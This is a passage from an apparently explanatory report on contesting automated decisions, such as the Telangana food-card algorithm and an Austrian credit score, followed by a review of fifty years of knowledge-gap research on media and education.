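# Will Advanced AI Widen Gaps in Who Can Understand and Contest Its Outputs?

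## What it means to understand, evaluate and contest an AI output

AI systems answer people's questions, score their loan applications and help officials decide who receives welfare benefits. An *AI output* is anything such a system produces that a person may rely on or be subject to, such as an answer, a score, a recommendation or a decision. Some outputs are wrong or unfair, and people differ in how well they can notice this and in what they can do about it. Since 1970, communication researchers have studied a similar *knowledge gap*, a difference in knowledge between groups of higher and lower education or status. According to their *knowledge gap hypothesis*, more media information tends to widen this gap. AI may likewise widen the gap in people's ability to judge AI outputs and challenge decisions, or it may narrow that gap by giving everyone a capable helper. This ability has several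 parts, which the case of a widow in Hyderabad illustrates.

### The steps of a challenge

Bismillah Bee peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana. Her family had a card for subsidised food, which let her buy rice at one rupee a kilogram when the market price was about 40. State officials cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and refused it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) traces the refusal to Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the system uses machine learning to estimate which records belong to the same person. It had matched Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller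 called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

To get the card back, Bee first had to know that a computer system was involved. Officials told her, but between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Next she had to understand the reason for the decision and judge whether it was right. The reason was simple: the system had linked her to a car. She could tell at once that this was wrong because she had never owned one. Then she needed evidence, because her word counted for little against the match. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. She also needed a forum, meaning a person or body with the power to change the decision, and she took her evidence to the officials.

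Bee could not complete the last step, getting a remedy. The officials admitted the error but then told her that her family's income was over the limit, which the reporters found to be untrue. An activist from ASEEM had gone to court on behalf of excluded families, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check all 1.9 million cancelled cards in the field. Bee was still waiting for her card in January 2024.

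Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, derived much the same sequence from a very different source, public submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics principles. They read 116 submissions and analysed the 65 that touched on appeals or redress. In those submissions, a person must learn that a decision exists and that there is a way to challenge it, get enough of an explanation to decide whether to challenge it, find a way to get a review, and finally receive a new decision. None of the submissions described how a person would get a review in practice.

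*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists the places where this sequence can break. A person may get no reason, a reason with no evidence to test it against, or evidence but no forum to take it to. She may find a forum that has no standards for deciding who is right, or she may win and see nothing corrected. Bee's challenge looks like a failure of remedy, though missing standards could also explain it, since the officials were free to introduce a new ground for refusal after the old one failed.

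### Having one ability without the others

*Understanding* an AI output means knowing that an AI system produced it and why the system produced it. *Evaluating* it means judging whether it is correct, fair or well supported. *Contesting* it means challenging it before someone who can change it. These are separate abilities, and people regularly have one but lack another.

Stewart describes a hypothetical loan applicant who understands why she was refused but cannot evaluate or contest the decision. The lender tells her that it refused the loan because she has a short credit history and too much debt for her income. She cannot check whether the lender had her data right, test whether a change would have altered the result, or compare herself with similar applicants, so she cannot tell whether the refusal was correct and has nothing to support an appeal.

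An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, was in nearly the opposite position. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data the firm disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, heise online's *ECJ* reports. She could see that something was wrong but had no idea what. She complained to the data protection authority and then went through a series of courts, a route that *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes as long.

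Her case also shows that the material a person needs to understand a decision may be useless for checking it, and vice versa. The administrative court in Vienna thought that CK should receive the data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, sets out the full list. A statistician could audit the score with this material, but most people could not. When the case reached the EU's highest court, the judges held that merely handing over an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. They suggested telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

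A statement such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher" is called a counterfactual explanation. These explanations are easy to follow, but they can steer a person away from contesting a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a hiring model rejects. The model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The explanation about experience helps him improve his chances next time while taking the rejection as given, which philosophers call *recourse*. The explanation about race gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. An employer that chooses which explanation to send has an obvious reason to prefer the one about experience.

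People can also contest a decision successfully without understanding what happened. Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager in Michigan, applied in August 2025 for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state's eligibility system, which is automated though the reporting does not call it AI, did not register her disability, and the state refused her for earning too much. She won in January after months of appeals, with help from a disability rights lawyer. The lawyer still could not get a meeting with state officials to find out what had gone wrong in the system, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. Noon, who described herself as tech-savvy, wanted to give up many times. The *administrative burden* wore her down. This term means the learning, paperwork and stress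 of claiming or defending an entitlement. Her lawyer helped her through it as an *intermediary*, a person or body that helps others contest decisions, as ASEEM did for Bee.

People may contest correct decisions or accept wrong ones, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how well they evaluate AI outputs.

### Consulting a chatbot and being subject to a decision

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement has chosen to ask, and she can ignore the answer, rephrase the question or look elsewhere. She usually has no forum for contesting the answer and little need of one, because she can disregard the advice without anyone else's agreement. The result depends almost entirely on how well she evaluates the answer, and the typical failure is *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong.

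A person whom a lender or welfare office has refused did not ask for the output and cannot ignore it. Stewart points out that people facing decisions about jobs, credit or housing have "limited alternatives". Even a person who correctly judges the refusal to be wrong is bound by it until somebody with authority agrees. Huang and Grote describe her relationship with the institution as adversarial, because she suspects an error and the institution may be better off if she never finds it. They also observe that the burden of proof shifts. Developers and institutions have to show that a system is reliable overall, but the individual has to find the mistake in her own case. Evidence that establishes a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, but overturning the decision takes more.

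The two situations can occur in one decision. Telangana's officials consulted an AI system and could go against its output if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it even when claimants brought proof. Bee therefore had to fight a refusal that resulted from an official's over-reliance on the system. Huang and Grote set such mixed cases aside and assume full automation, because otherwise the person affected must also work out what the human decision-maker did with the system's recommendation. This simplification is reasonable for a philosophical paper, but many real cases are closer to Bee's.

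### What a person can contest

A person can contest the data, the rule, the result, or the use of the system at all. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) writes out an automated decision in a form that shows most of these. For example, a bank considering a loan cannot observe whether the applicant will repay (*y* = 1) or default (*y* = 0). The true facts about her are *x*, but the bank works from the facts on file, *x̃*. A model uses these to estimate her probability of repayment, *p̂*(*x̃*), and the bank lends if the estimate is above a threshold, *τ*. If *τ* is 0.80 and her estimate is 0.73, the bank refuses.

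- **The data.** The file may be wrong, so that *x̃* differs from *x*. If the bank recorded her salary incorrectly and the true figure gives an estimate of 0.85, she should get the loan by the bank's own standards. Bee's car was an error of this kind.
- **The rule.** The model may estimate badly for people like her, or depend on something it should not, such as race. Freiesleben and colleagues give particular weight to cases where several models with equally good support disagree about the same person, since the bank then has no good reason to prefer the one that refuses her. She might also object to the threshold, on the ground that 0.80 turns away too many people who would repay. That is a quarrel with the bank's values, which the three authors leave out of their account.
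- **The result.** Even with a correct file and a sound model, the decision can be wrong about her, because probabilities are not certainties. A student whom a detection program flags for cheating may have dated drafts that the program never took into account.
- **The use of the system.** No term in the formula covers the objection that an institution should not decide this way at all. When Covid restrictions stopped school exams in the United Kingdom in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set final-year grades. Students protested, and teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades, as Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) recounts.

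These objections demand very different things of the person who raises them. Bee knew whether she owned a car and didn't need to understand machine learning to say so. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) argues more generally that a person may not need to understand an algorithm's internal logic, depending on what she wants to contest. Objecting to a rule is far harder. When a school district in Houston ended teachers' contracts on the strength of algorithmic performance scores, the company behind the scores called its equations, source code and assumptions trade secrets. Seven teachers and their union had to argue, successfully, that they could not meaningfully challenge their dismissal without this information. Several of the Australian submissions concluded that individuals should be able to bring class actions or have others contest on their behalf. A gap between groups may therefore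 be small when the data is wrong and large when the rule is wrong, so a study of only one kind of error could mislead about the other.

### Measuring a gap

Whether a gap is growing depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose researchers use a 100-point test to measure how well people understand and judge AI outputs. They give it to a group with less education and a group with more, once before AI tools spread and once after. All the scores in this table are invented.

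| | Less educated | More educated | Difference | Ratio of points scored | Ratio of points missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| After, if the less educated gain more | 50 | 80 | 30 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| After, if both groups gain by half | 30 | 90 | 60 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The *difference* is the higher average minus the lower, and the *ratio* is the higher divided by the lower. The *floor* is the level reached by the least informed group. If scores rise from 20 and 60 to 50 and 80, the difference falls from 40 points to 30. If they rise to 30 and 90 instead, both groups gain by half, so the ratio stays at 3 but the difference grows to 60 points. A researcher who reported only the ratio would miss that increase. The floor rises in both cases.

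Public health researchers have argued about this for years, because they have to say whether the health gap between rich and poor is widening. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, found no consensus on which measure is most meaningful, and Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, noted that studies often fail to report both relative and absolute measures. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the presence of something or its absence, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains for disease. The last column of the table shows the same thing for test scores. When the less educated rise from 20 to 50 and the more educated from 60 to 80, the ratio of points scored falls, but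 the ratio of points missed rises from 2 to 2.5.

Ratios are also unstable when the numbers are small, as *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* reports from data on 92 countries. This matters for appeals, which can be rare. If one refused applicant in a thousand appeals in one group and three in a thousand in another, the ratio is 3, the same as in the first row of the table, but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. Test scores, by contrast, can mislead near the top of the scale. A group that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most ten points, so an easy test will tend to show a narrowing gap whatever happens to the underlying ability.

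For a person facing a wrong decision, having the minimum skill needed to contest it may matter more than either measure of the gap. If completing an appeal form takes a score of 45 on the invented test, the average member of the less educated group can complete it after a rise from 20 to 50, but not after a rise from 20 to 30. The gap itself matters where people compete, for instance for a reviewer's limited time, or where institutions respond mainly to those who complain well.

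The question, then, is whether the spread of AI widens or narrows the gaps between people with more and less education in understanding, evaluating and contesting, and whether the least informed become able to challenge a wrong decision. The answers could easily differ for each ability. A chatbot that explained every refusal letter in plain words would help the least informed understand decisions, but the gap in contesting might remain if winning still took a lawyer.

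## The knowledge gap in surveys and field studies since 1970

Researchers have measured who learns from newspapers and television for more than fifty years, mostly by asking people about politics and science. Their findings are therefore direct evidence about who understands information, weaker evidence about who can evaluate it, and almost no evidence about who can contest a decision. They are still the closest precedent for asking whom a new source of information, such as chatbots, helps most.

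### The hypothesis of 1970

*Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed that as the mass media carry more information into a society, people of higher status tend to pick it up faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them grows. The paper used education as its measure of status. An earlier publicity campaign to teach adults in Cincinnati about the United Nations fit this pattern. It reached mainly younger people, men and the better educated, who tended to be interested and informed already. Less educated and older people, whom the organisers had hoped to reach, ignored it almost entirely.

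They drew two predictions from this rule. Over time, knowledge of a heavily publicised topic should grow faster among the better educated. At any one time, education and knowledge should be more strongly correlated on heavily publicised topics than on less publicised ones. A researcher can test this second prediction with a single round of interviews.

Tichenor and colleagues expected five factors to produce the gap. Better-educated people have stronger communication skills, so they read and understand more. They already know more, so they notice topics in the news and follow them more easily. They have more social contact with people who discuss public affairs. They also choose to see more news. The researchers called this selective exposure and included in it the general tendency to accept and remember whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The fifth factor is the media system. In 1970 most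 science and public affairs news appeared in print, which higher-status people read more. Editors catered to these readers and dropped topics that were no longer new, so the news lacked the constant repetition that makes advertisements easy to learn from.

Selective exposure and the media system mainly affect which information people choose or happen to see (selection), while skills and stored knowledge mainly affect how much people learn from the same information (processing). If every household read the same newspaper, differences in selection would shrink but differences in processing would remain.

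Tichenor and colleagues expected less educated people to learn too, but more slowly, so the gap could widen even as they learned more. They confined the hypothesis to science and public affairs news of general interest, leaving out stock prices, society news, sport and gardening. They assumed that a population does not lose knowledge during a study, and that news coverage has not yet reached the point where more of it teaches people little. They also suspected that television might work differently from print and even equalize knowledge, because watching it had less to do with education.

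### Moon polls, a newspaper strike and an experiment

Most of the evidence in the 1970 paper came from older studies. In one, researchers followed how two news stories spread in 1964: the fall of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a scandal over Walter Jenkins, an aide to President Johnson. Better-educated people heard sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over the next two days.

Between 1949 and 1965, George Gallup's polling organisation asked Americans four times whether they expected people to reach the moon. The share who did rose from under 20 percent to over 80 percent among the college-educated, but only to 38 percent among people who had only been to grade school. The college-educated were therefore less than 20 points ahead in 1949 and more than 40 points ahead in 1965. Polls on satellites and on smoking and cancer showed a similar pattern, though the link between education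 and beliefs about smoking stayed weak.

None of these polls measured what people had read or watched, so Tichenor and colleagues had to infer that news coverage caused the change. Over those sixteen years, schools also changed, and the college-educated group came to include more young people. The pollsters asked about the next 50 years in 1954 and about the next 20 in the other three polls. The question also called for a forecast, and the researchers assumed that believing in a moon landing reflected knowledge, though a well-informed person in 1949 could reasonably have said no.

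If news widens the knowledge gap, losing access to news should narrow it. In 1959, Merrill Samuelson gave an 11-question current events test to people in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby community that still had its daily paper. College-educated people answered on average 0.44 more questions correctly than people with a high school education in the strike community, compared with 1.08 more in the other community.

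The gap was narrower in the strike community, but both groups also scored lower there. The college-educated averaged 4.51 in the strike community and 5.46 in the other, while the high school group averaged 4.07 and 4.38. If the strike caused the difference, it narrowed the gap by making both groups less informed, especially the college-educated. But nobody had tested either community before the strike, and education may always have mattered less in the strike community, which was larger, more industrial and of lower status. The comparison also omits the least educated, because the sample from the other community included only nine people who had not finished high school.

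The last piece of evidence was a field experiment with 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul in April 1968. Interviewers gave each person two newspaper articles about science, took each one back after the person read it, and asked what was in it. The experts quoted in the articles then used a seven-point scale to rate the accuracy of every statement the readers made. A reader's score was the number of statements rated above the midpoint. Tichenor and colleagues counted a topic as more publicised if it had appeared on the front page of a local daily at least twice in the previous year, or at least four times for social science topics.

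They then calculated the correlation (*r*) between education and these scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together.

| | More publicised topics | Less publicised topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and biology, first article read | 0.109 | 0.032 |
| Medicine and biology, second article read | 0.264 | 0.165 |
| Social science, first article read | 0.278 | 0.228 |
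| Social science, second article read | 0.282 | 0.117 |

Education mattered more for the more publicised topics in all four rows, as the hypothesis predicts. But each figure comes from only 84 to 111 people, and by a standard test for comparing two correlations, each of the four differences could easily be due to chance. Four independent comparisons would all favour the hypothesis by chance one time in sixteen, and these were not fully independent because some people appear in both a first-article and a second-article row. The researchers also could not assign publicity at random, so topics that reach the front page may differ from other topics in ways that suit educated readers.

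So the original evidence is only suggestive. All of it points the same way, but the polls that show the largest effect give the least information about its cause.

### When a gap closes

Everyone learns some things eventually. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the July 1969 moon landing had convinced people at every level of education that humans could reach the moon. They thought this was probably an exception, because the media usually drop a story before less educated people have caught up. For instance, the media virtually ignored satellites once people had been in orbit.

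James Ettema and Gerald Kline (1977), in *Deficits, Differences, and Ceilings*, gave a fuller account of when gaps close. They asked whether less educated people lack the ability to learn from the news or lack a reason to. A lack of ability should produce a gap on almost every topic, while a gap caused by lack of motivation should shrink or disappear when the less educated have as much use for the information as anyone else. They put more weight on motivation, and restated the hypothesis as a widening gap between people who want or can use a piece of information and people who neither want it nor can use it.

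They also pointed out that a gap closes when the better informed reach a ceiling and the others catch up. Some ceilings are real because there is nothing more to know, as with the simple fact that a president has resigned. Others are imposed when a news report leaves out everything beyond the basic fact, a questionnaire asks only easy questions, or people decide that they know enough. A gap that closes under an imposed ceiling may reopen as soon as someone supplies more information or asks a harder question.

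Some of the knowledge a person needs to challenge a decision has a real ceiling, a point past which there is nothing more to learn. For example, a letter that clearly states the deadline for an appeal could bring everyone to the same level. On Ettema and Kline's account, a gap in knowledge about whether a credit model treats a group of applicants fairly would be much harder to close, because that knowledge has no such ceiling.

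### Combining the studies

By the 2000s there were enough studies for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into an average. *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (Hwang and Jeong, 2009) covered thirty-five years of research, with 71 results from 46 studies according to the blog post *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010). The average correlation between education and knowledge was 0.28. Its square is about 0.08, so education accounts for roughly 8 percent of the variation in what people know. Another meta-analysis, *Does Interpersonal Discussion Increase Political Knowledge?*, found a smaller average correlation of 0.15 between knowledge and how often people discuss public affairs, which gives some support to the idea that social contact contributes to the gap.

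A correlation of 0.28 confirms that a gap exists, but Tichenor and colleagues had predicted that it would widen. Hwang and Jeong found no support for that prediction. The gap was no larger for heavily publicised issues than for others, and its size did not differ over time. Gaziano criticised the meta-analysis, and the dispute seems to have been mainly over how it tested the hypothesis. Hwang and Jeong clarified their method in *Response to "Notes on 'Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis'"* (2010).

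The gap was smaller for health and science than for social and political topics, and smaller for local or personal issues than for international ones. This fits the idea that motivation matters, since people with little schooling have as much reason as anyone to care about their health and their neighbourhood. *Knowledge Gap Research* reports that gaps were also smaller when researchers counted the arguments a person could list, whatever their quality, than when they tested awareness of an issue or knowledge of facts.

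Ten years later, another meta-analysis, Lind and Boomgaarden's *What we do and don’t know* (2019), reviewed studies published between 1966 and 2018. It also found that more educated people know more, wherever researchers had collected the data. Unlike the earlier meta-analysis, it found support for the central claim that more media information increases the divide. Television maintained the existing gap, while print and especially online media appeared to increase it.

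Differences between media could explain part of the disagreement. If newspapers widen the gap and television does not change it, a comparison that combines the two will show a weaker effect than one that looks at newspapers separately. Lind and Boomgaarden could also draw on nine more years of research, from a period when far more people got their news online, so their result is probably the better guide. But it means the answer depends on the medium, so the studies that compare media directly deserve a closer look.

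### Print, television and online news

Television takes less effort to follow than print. Pictures and sound hold attention and help people with weaker reading skills understand a story, and everyone who watches a broadcast gets the same number of items in the same time. A skilled reader, however, can get through more of a newspaper in half an hour than an unskilled one. Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality*, therefore expected television to help the less educated most and newspapers to help the more educated most.

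They tested this by surveying the same Dutch people in February, April and June 2015. In February 6,386 people completed the questionnaire, and 3,270 were still taking part in June. The design avoids a weakness of the moon polls because it measured people's news habits before the events it later asked about had happened. In April, for example, respondents had to name the state-owned bank that had got into trouble over directors' bonuses. The researchers found no items about the bonuses in a set of Dutch newspapers, news programmes and a newswire in the eight weeks before the study began, and 85 during it, so anyone who knew the answer in April had almost certainly learned it since February.

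People who followed more news of any kind learned more. Newspapers and news websites helped the more and less educated equally, contrary to expectation in the case of newspapers. Television news helped the less educated more. With other influences at their average, the published coefficients give the number of correct answers a person added in each round of the survey as

1.44 + 0.08*E* + 0.06*T* − 0.01*ET*

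where *E* is education and *T* is television news viewing, both in standard deviations from the average. The last term makes television less useful as education rises. Take two people, one a standard deviation above average in education and the other a standard deviation below. If neither watches television news, the more educated person gains about 0.20 more correct answers per round. If both watch all three main news programmes nearly every day, the advantage drops to about 0.12. Television slowed the growth of the gap, in other words, but did not reverse it.

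This effect is small and not very secure. Its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.024 in the main analysis but rose to 0.10 under a method that handles unevenly distributed data better. A ceiling effect may also have exaggerated the levelling, because each round added only two new questions and people got 1.45 of them right on average, so the best informed could not score much above the average. The people who stayed to the end were 61 years old on average and lived in a country with a strong public broadcaster, so the result may not hold for younger audiences elsewhere.

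A much larger survey suggests that how demanding a source is may matter more than whether it uses print or pictures. In *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26,000 people in Western democracies in May and June 2022 and tested their knowledge with four questions, such as who leads the European Commission. People who often read newspapers knew more than those who did not, and the difference was larger among the highly educated.

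The pattern changed when Van Aelst and colleagues separated different kinds of newspaper and broadcaster. They estimated how much stronger the link between using a source and knowing more was for the most educated people than for the least educated. For upmarket newspapers, which run longer articles and more political news, the difference was +0.386, so the most educated readers benefited most. For mass-market newspapers it was −0.192, and for public service television −0.221, so the less educated benefited most. For commercial television, the link did not differ significantly by education, and heavy viewers knew less overall.

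These opposite results may help explain why newspapers had a neutral effect in the Dutch panel. Boukes and Vliegenthart combined popular and quality papers, so a widening effect from one and a narrowing effect from the other could have cancelled out. However, they argue that the two types of paper differ less in the Netherlands than in Britain or Germany, which would make any opposing effects smaller.

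Van Aelst and colleagues say that their study does not test the knowledge gap hypothesis. They interviewed each person only once, so they cannot show that people learned from watching public television. Less educated people who choose to watch it may be more interested in politics than similar people who do not, though the analysis adjusts for the interest people reported. The benefit also depends on the broadcaster. In Poland, Romania and the United States, people who watched more public service news knew less. The researchers suggest that political control of broadcasting may explain the result in Poland.

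The evidence on online news is harder to interpret, partly because the term covers many things. Yang and Grabe's *Knowledge acquisition gaps* compared news in a newspaper with news online in an experiment with 123 South Koreans. Highly educated people understood both equally well, while less educated people learned more from the newspaper. This fits Lind and Boomgaarden's conclusion that online media widen the gap more than print. In the Dutch panel, however, news websites helped everyone equally. Most of those sites carried the same kind of text as the printed papers, so moving it to a screen may have changed little.

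Social media may not teach people enough to create much of a gap. The meta-analysis *Do people learn about politics on social media?* combined 76 studies with 442,136 participants and found no evidence of political learning in observational studies and only small gains in experiments. In the 18-country survey, people who got more of their news from social media or messaging apps such as WhatsApp knew less than others, and this association did not differ significantly by education. A new medium can apparently leave the gap unchanged without making people better informed.

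Nearly all of this research depends on people's own reports of what they read and watch. More recent studies, such as *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (2025), use digital records of news exposure instead.

### When beliefs follow politics instead of education

Douglas Blanks Hindman, a communication researcher at Washington State University, began to doubt the standard account when his children told him that a friend's parents, whom he knew to be highly educated, did not believe in global warming. He proposed the *belief gap hypothesis*, which holds that once an issue becomes politically divisive, people's answers to factual questions depend more on their political side than on their schooling.

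Hindman first tested the belief gap hypothesis on five national telephone surveys that the Pew Research Center commissioned between June 2006 and June 2008. According to the summary in Kyshia (2013), *Climate Change and the Belief Gap Hypothesis*, ideology was a better predictor than education of whether Americans thought there was solid evidence that the earth was warming. There was only weak support for the prediction that liberals and conservatives would move further apart over time.

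Hindman then examined whether people knew what was in President Obama's health care law, using surveys that covered four provisions, including the requirement to have health insurance or pay a fine. Party affiliation predicted the answers and education did not, according to Washington State Magazine's *Believe it or not* (2013). One of his colleagues suggested that because the fine made Democrats look bad, Republicans would say it was in the law and Democrats might deny it. The Republicans would be right, but their answers would reflect party loyalty more than knowledge of the law.

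Across the whole literature, Lind and Boomgaarden likewise found that more educated people knew more about politically uncontested topics, but that this link did not hold for contested ones. Consistent with this, *The Knowledge Gap Versus the Belief Gap and Abstinence-Only Sex Education* (2015) used three national surveys and found that liberals and conservatives developed different beliefs about whether abstinence-only education works, while the gap between people of higher and lower status did not widen.

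The 18-country survey allows a rough comparison of how education and ideology relate to misperceptions. Besides testing political knowledge, Van Aelst and colleagues asked people to judge statements about two contested subjects, COVID-19 and climate change, and counted confident belief in a false statement as a misperception. People on the political right held 75 percent more misperceptions than people on the left, while the least educated held 15 percent more than the most educated.

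Some sources that narrowed the gap in political knowledge did not narrow the gap in misperceptions. People who often watched public service television held fewer misperceptions at every level of education, but the difference was greatest among the highly educated, who had fewer to begin with. Highly educated people who often watched commercial television held more misperceptions than similar people who rarely watched it, while less educated frequent viewers held, if anything, slightly fewer than their counterparts. Van Aelst and colleagues suggest that educated viewers may be choosing or interpreting news to suit their views. If they are right, the skills that help people learn uncontested facts can also help them defend a mistaken belief.

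The belief gap also has limits. Saldaña, McGregor and Johnson interviewed a national sample of Americans twice about climate change and Syrian refugees, and found that the effect of education on false beliefs varied with the issue and with people's politics. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, looked at a range of controversial scientific issues and found surprisingly little disagreement between partisans on many of them. Education is likely to be a better predictor than politics of who notices a benefits algorithm's mistake in someone's file, because whether it made one is seldom a partisan question. Whether governments should use such algorithms at all could easily become one, however.

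## Whether gaps come from exposure, motivation or skill

Surveys that find a knowledge gap rarely show what causes it, and the cause determines what would help. Suppose a welfare office publishes a guide to appealing against automated decisions, and less educated claimants still know less about appeals than others. If they never saw the guide, the office could print it on the back of every refusal letter. If they saw it but were not motivated to read it, a small payment might persuade them. If they read it but could not follow it, neither measure would help much.

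These explanations are hard to separate because motivation affects both how much information people look at and how closely they examine it. The most useful studies therefore either record what people looked at or change one cause while holding the others constant.

### More channels and more ways to avoid the news

Markus Prior, in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), argued that motivation matters most when people have many channels to choose from. In the 1960s and 1970s, American television networks showed the news around dinner time and late in the evening. Many viewers turned on the television and then picked whatever they disliked least, so people with little interest in politics saw the news anyway and learned something from it. Cable television and the Internet gave them entertainment at every hour. Prior expected people who like news to use the extra choice to learn more, and people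 who prefer entertainment to stop watching news and learn less.

On this account, television can narrow the gap among people who watch the news and still widen it in the population as a whole, because fewer uninterested people watch the news when they have more channels to choose from.

Prior tested the argument on 2,358 randomly selected Americans in early 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. They ranked their favourite television genres, which gave each person an entertainment score, *R*, from 0 (likes news best) to 5 (dislikes news). Half scored 4, meaning that they neither ranked news among their four favourites nor disliked it. Prior then estimated what predicted political knowledge in 2003, holding constant knowledge in 2002, education, income and other characteristics. The terms for preference and media access, in points on the knowledge scale, were

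0.43*C* + 0.66*N* + 0.03*R* − 0.23*RC* − 0.22*RN*

where *C* is 1 for people with cable or satellite television and *N* is 1 for people with Internet access on a home computer. For someone with neither, a preference for entertainment makes almost no difference. For someone with both, each step towards entertainment lowers the score by 0.42 points. Having both media therefore adds 1.09 points for a person who likes news best and subtracts 0.71 for a person who is indifferent to it. A similar pattern appeared in voting. Cable and Internet access raised the predicted chance of voting from about 0.65 to 0.82 among people who ranked news in their top three, and lowered it from about 0.69 to 0.64 among those who were indifferent or disliked it.

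Among people with both media, knowledge differed by about 27 percent across the full range of preferences and by about 9 percent across the full range of education. Prior concluded that in such an environment the main obstacle to an informed public is "lack of motivation, not lack of skills or resources".

The data do not quite support the second half of that sentence. A person who finds the news hard to follow has a good reason to prefer a sitcom, so a preference for entertainment may partly reflect weak skills. One of Prior's control variables also suggests that skill matters. People whose main language was English scored 2.39 points higher than others, a larger gap than the 2.1 points between the extremes of entertainment preference among people with both media. Following the news is harder in a second language, though some of the difference could come from answering the survey in one.

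The argument is also weaker for the Internet than for cable. In national surveys from 1996 and 2000, which measured preferences more crudely, Prior again found that preference mattered more for knowledge among cable subscribers, but Internet access made no significant difference to how much it mattered. The pattern also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, looked at 18 established democracies between 1995 and 2015 and found no general support for the idea that more choice widens the gap.

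### News that people come across by accident

People uninterested in news may still learn from it if a website puts it in front of them. Kobayashi, Hoshino and Suzuki (2017), in *Inadvertent Learning on a Portal Site*, changed the mix of news and entertainment in the headline section of a major web portal for three months. When the portal showed more news, people who prefer entertainment kept using it, learned from the headlines, and caught up somewhat with people who prefer news. Prior's argument implies that they would have gone elsewhere. The effect lasted for at least two months, according to a follow-up survey.

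Other evidence suggests that this depends on the site. *Online Incidental Exposure to News Can Minimize Interest-Based Political Knowledge Gaps* found evidence of accidental learning online in surveys from the 2012 and 2016 American presidential elections. But *Experimental social psychological study on political learning in a highly information-oriented society* (Kobayashi, 2015) reported that news on Yahoo! JAPAN narrowed the gap, while election campaigning on social media did not.

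Accidental exposure can also teach everyone without changing the gap. Leeper (2020), in *Raising the floor or closing the gap*, ran a large experiment on knowledge of the crisis in Syria and found that people with different media preferences learned similar amounts from the news. If an interested person knows six facts and an uninterested person knows two, and each learns three more, the difference is still four. Leeper concluded that accidental exposure would usually sustain or widen gaps, and that closing them may be impossible.

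The portal experiment probably had a different result because people who like news would have read much of it anyway. The extra headlines mainly reached people who would otherwise have missed the stories. To narrow a gap, then, a publisher has to reach the people who lack the information. Supplying more of it to everybody may raise what the least informed people know without narrowing the gap.

Headlines written to attract attention can leave uninterested readers knowing less. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) gave some freelance writers an incentive to attract attention to scientific findings. Their texts contained less information but were no less accurate. Interested readers looked for more information and ended up knowing more, while the majority, who did not look further, ended up knowing less.

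### Tracking what people read

Most of these studies compare people by their interests, but the knowledge gap hypothesis is about education. In *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, Wirz, de León and colleagues compared people by education and also recorded what they read, using surveys and the browsing records of 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The timing suited the question because the topic was new to everyone and there was an enormous amount of news about it.

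Wirz and colleagues found that less educated people read less online news, including less about COVID-19. They knew less than better educated people about the origin of the virus, but as much about its severity. However, they learned more from the COVID-19 news they did see. The researchers concluded that knowledge gaps come mainly from which news people choose to read.

This is good evidence against the view that less educated people cannot learn from the news, but it does not show that they process information better. Someone who has read twenty articles about the virus will learn little from the next one, so people who had read fewer may have gained more from each even with equal or weaker skills. The researchers also observed what people chose to read instead of assigning it, so the less educated people who read a lot about COVID-19 may have been unusually interested in it. Almost everyone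 had a reason to pay attention in early 2020, so the same people might learn less from an article about pension reform.

### Encouraging people to search

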